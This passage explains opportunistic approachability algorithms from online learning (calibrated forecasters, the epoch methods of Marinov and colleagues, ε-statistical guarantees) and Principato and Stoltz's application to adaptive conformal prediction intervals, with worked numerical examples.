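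When the opponent is an environment, its mixed actions may have no clear meaning. Suppose it alternates between actions 1 and 2. The frequency of 2 is 1/2 over every pair of rounds, so we would like the agent to earn an average reward of 1. Forecasting 1/2 in every round is calibrated, and responding to this forecast earns that reward. But a forecaster that predicts every action correctly is also calibrated. Responding to its forecasts earns 1 against action 1 and 1/2 against action 2, or 3/4 on average. The better forecasts lead to a lower reward because the agent then meets the budget separately in the rounds where the opponent plays 2, and leaves it unused in the others.

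Bernstein and colleagues restore the guarantee by constructing a calibrated forecaster whose probabilities of announcing each forecast change slowly over time. The opponent's frequencies must then stay close to Q within blocks of rounds that are short or grow slowly. Restricting only the overall frequency isn't enough, because the two-phase opponent ends with a frequency of 1/2 and still holds the agent to 3/4.

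### Two learners instead of a forecaster

The 2014 method relies on a given calibrated forecaster, so it is as slow as calibration. Marinov and colleagues avoid calibration by assuming the agent sees the opponent's mixed action after each round. They take Q to be the convex hull of the mixed actions the opponent used, and call a strategy with this guarantee strictly opportunistic. Their algorithm closely resembles Mannor and colleagues' block method for unknown games, except that a learner chooses the directions. This outer learner picks a direction w of length at most 1 for each of several epochs of equal length. In each epoch, a new inner learner, such as online gradient descent, picks the agent's mixed actions, using the scalar payoff ⟨w, r(p, q)⟩ as its loss. The target point is r(p*(q̂), q̂), where q̂ is the average of the opponent's mixed actions over the epoch. After each epoch, the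 outer learner moves its direction towards the epoch's average payoff minus the target point.

Because q̂ is an average of points in Q, it lies in Q, and the target point lies in S(Q). The distance to S(Q) is at most the inner learner's regret per round plus the outer learner's regret per epoch.

If the agent's action set has dimension d, the first term is of order d divided by the square root of the epoch length, and the second is of order 1 divided by the square root of the number of epochs. Using about √T/d epochs makes the two terms equal and gives an error of order √d · T^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. For 10,000 rounds of the worked game, that means 100 epochs of 100 rounds. The algorithm runs in polynomial time if projecting onto the agent's action set and computing responses both take polynomial time.

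In many problems the agent sees only the action the opponent drew. The convex hull of actions 1 and 2 contains every q, so once both have occurred, the strict guarantee is no better than the ordinary one. The epoch method still adapts in the worked game because it uses only averages over epochs, which come close to the underlying probabilities. When q changes, the response payoff changes by at most √5 times as much. Seeing drawn actions therefore adds at most √5 times the average distance of the epoch frequencies from Q. For a fair coin and epochs of 100 rounds, this bound is about 0.09.

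### Faster rates

A second algorithm by Marinov and colleagues reduces the error to order (d/T)^(1/3), again up to logarithmic factors. The inner learner's loss for p is now the largest scalar payoff that p would give against any of the opponent's mixed actions so far in the epoch. This maximum can only rise, and its total rise within an epoch is bounded. Some learners have regret that grows only logarithmically when losses change so little, so the epochs can be shorter and the direction can change more often.

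The target point is the response to a fictitious opponent who plays whichever mixed action is worst for the agent in direction w, chosen from the convex hull of what the real opponent played in the epoch. Halving the error takes 8 times as many rounds instead of 16, but the inner learner works on a grid of the agent's mixed actions, and the grid's size can grow exponentially with d. The method also loses its advantage if the agent sees only drawn actions, since the largest payoff against 1 or 2 is also the largest against any q.

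In two special cases, the error falls like 1/√T. If the payoff is a single number, the agent can use the payoff of its response to the first mixed action it observes as a fixed target. A no-regret learner pushes the average payoff towards this target, and the agent restarts the learner whenever the average crosses the target.

In the other case, the opponent's action set has at most two dimensions, which covers games with up to three opponent actions. The agent acts as if the opponent will stay within the convex hull of its past mixed actions. A new mixed action outside the hull causes an error proportional to its distance from the hull. Each such action also enlarges the hull's area or perimeter, and both are bounded, so these distances add up to at most order √T.

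In the worked game, q is a number between 0 and 1, so the distances add up to at most 1. We can apply the idea to Bernstein and Shimkin's method by limiting q* to the interval between the lowest and highest q seen so far. Their proof, with the extra errors included, then gives

d(r̄_T, S(Q)) ≤ ρ/√T + ρ/T.

After 1,200 rounds this is about 0.051, compared with 0.050 for the ordinary target. Adapting to Q therefore adds only about 0.001 for an agent that sees each q.

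The geometric argument gets weaker as the dimension grows. In k dimensions, its simplest version gives an error of order T^(−1/k), which is worse than T^(−1/3) when k > 3. Marinov and colleagues don't know whether an efficient algorithm can reach 1/√T in general, and they have no lower bound that rules it out.

They prove that the error must depend on the dimension, unlike Blackwell's ρ/√n. In their example, the agent picks a sign for each of d coordinates. The opponent then reveals a random sign for a new coordinate in each round, and the payoff is 1 if the agent guessed it and −1 if not. After d rounds, the expected average payoff is 0, but S(Q) contains only the number 1.

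### A few exceptional rounds

Under the strict definition, one unusual round can enlarge Q. If q is at most 1/2 in 980 rounds and equal to 1 in another 20, the strict guarantee allows for every q up to 1. Marinov and colleagues therefore also define an ε-statistical version, in which Q is the intersection of all convex hulls that contain at least a fraction 1 − ε of the opponent's mixed actions. With ε = 2%, Q in this example lies within [0, 1/2].

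Bernstein and colleagues required the average distance from the opponent's mixed actions to Q to vanish in the long run. Marinov and colleagues show that a similar condition isn't enough over a fixed number of rounds when the response map has a jump. An opponent who always plays at the jump is very close to two different sets Q whose targets are far apart, and no agent can be near both targets.

Both rates also hold in the statistical version, with an additional error of order (εd)^(1/3). For ε = 2% and d = 1, this error is about 0.27 before constants, more than the 1/4 of reward the agent can gain. Computing the target points can also take time exponential in the number of payoff coordinates. Neither problem arises in the worked game, because its response payoff changes continuously with q. The epoch method can use q̂ as it is, and the exceptional rounds add at most √5 times the average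 distance from q to [0, 1/2]. That distance is 0.01, so they add at most about 0.02.

### Prediction intervals

Principato and Stoltz apply the 2014 method to adaptive conformal inference, which turns point predictions into intervals online. The forecaster has a prediction rule and a list of its errors in n past cases. Each round, the forecaster picks a level a from 0, 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), ..., 1. The interval extends on both sides of the prediction by the past error of rank (n + 1)(1 − a), counted from the smallest. Level 0 gives the widest interval, whose half-width L is a known bound on the errors, and level 1 gives an empty one.

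The opponent's action is the lowest level at which the interval misses the outcome. The first entry of the payoff vector is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and the second is the interval's length. The target set requires a miss rate of at most α and an average length of at most ℓ, where ℓ should be as small as possible.

Suppose the nine past errors of a temperature forecast are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on up to 4.5 degrees, L is 9 degrees and α is 15%. If the new errors are exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that their order carries no information, the intervals at level 0.1 are 9 degrees long and miss 10% of outcomes. If the outcomes are arbitrary, no strategy can guarantee an average length below (1 − α) · 2L, or 15.3 degrees, because every outcome might lie outside all but the widest interval. A forecaster can achieve this length without learning anything, by choosing the widest interval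 with probability 85% and the empty one otherwise.

The opportunistic strategy uses a calibrated forecast of the opponent's action to pick the highest level that would miss at most a fraction α of outcomes if the forecast were correct. Its long-run miss rate is at most α for any data. If the errors are exchangeable, the forecasts approach the uniform distribution and the average length converges to 9 degrees, provided α is not one of the levels. If the new errors follow a different but fixed distribution, the length adjusts to that distribution, apart from borderline cases.

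The original online method, which Gibbs and Candès published in 2021, raises the level slightly after each hit and lowers it after each miss. It also controls the miss rate, but its intervals are longer than necessary on exchangeable data, according to a 2022 analysis that Principato and Stoltz cite. For arbitrary data, the opportunistic strategy guarantees only the maximum length of 18 degrees, because it never randomizes its responses.

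Blackwell's algorithm would not settle on the 9-degree interval even if the forecaster projected onto S(Q), knowing that the data was exchangeable. Whenever the miss rate was too high and the average length too low, it would choose the widest interval, and in the opposite case it would choose the empty one. The averages would converge to the right values, but many individual intervals would be useless.

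Principato and Stoltz also cover data that is almost exchangeable, where the intervals are at most one level wider. Their condition is very strict, though, because the probabilities of the opponent's actions must differ from uniform by less than 1/(n + 1) in total, which becomes harder to meet with more past data. They apply this result to errors that each carry over a fraction φ of the previous one. With 99 past errors, their bounds require φ to be below 0.00005, far less than the correlation expected in a typical time series.

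The paper reports no experiments and leaves open how quickly the miss rate and the length can converge together. At the calibration rate it quotes, halving the error with 100 possible opponent actions would take about 10^30 times as many rounds. It suggests the algorithms of Marinov and colleagues as a faster alternative. But the forecaster sees only the opponent's action in each round, not the probabilities behind it, so the strict guarantee adds nothing once every action has occurred. The epoch method looks more suitable because the response is the same for all frequencies close enough to uniform, and averages over long epochs are that close to uniform.
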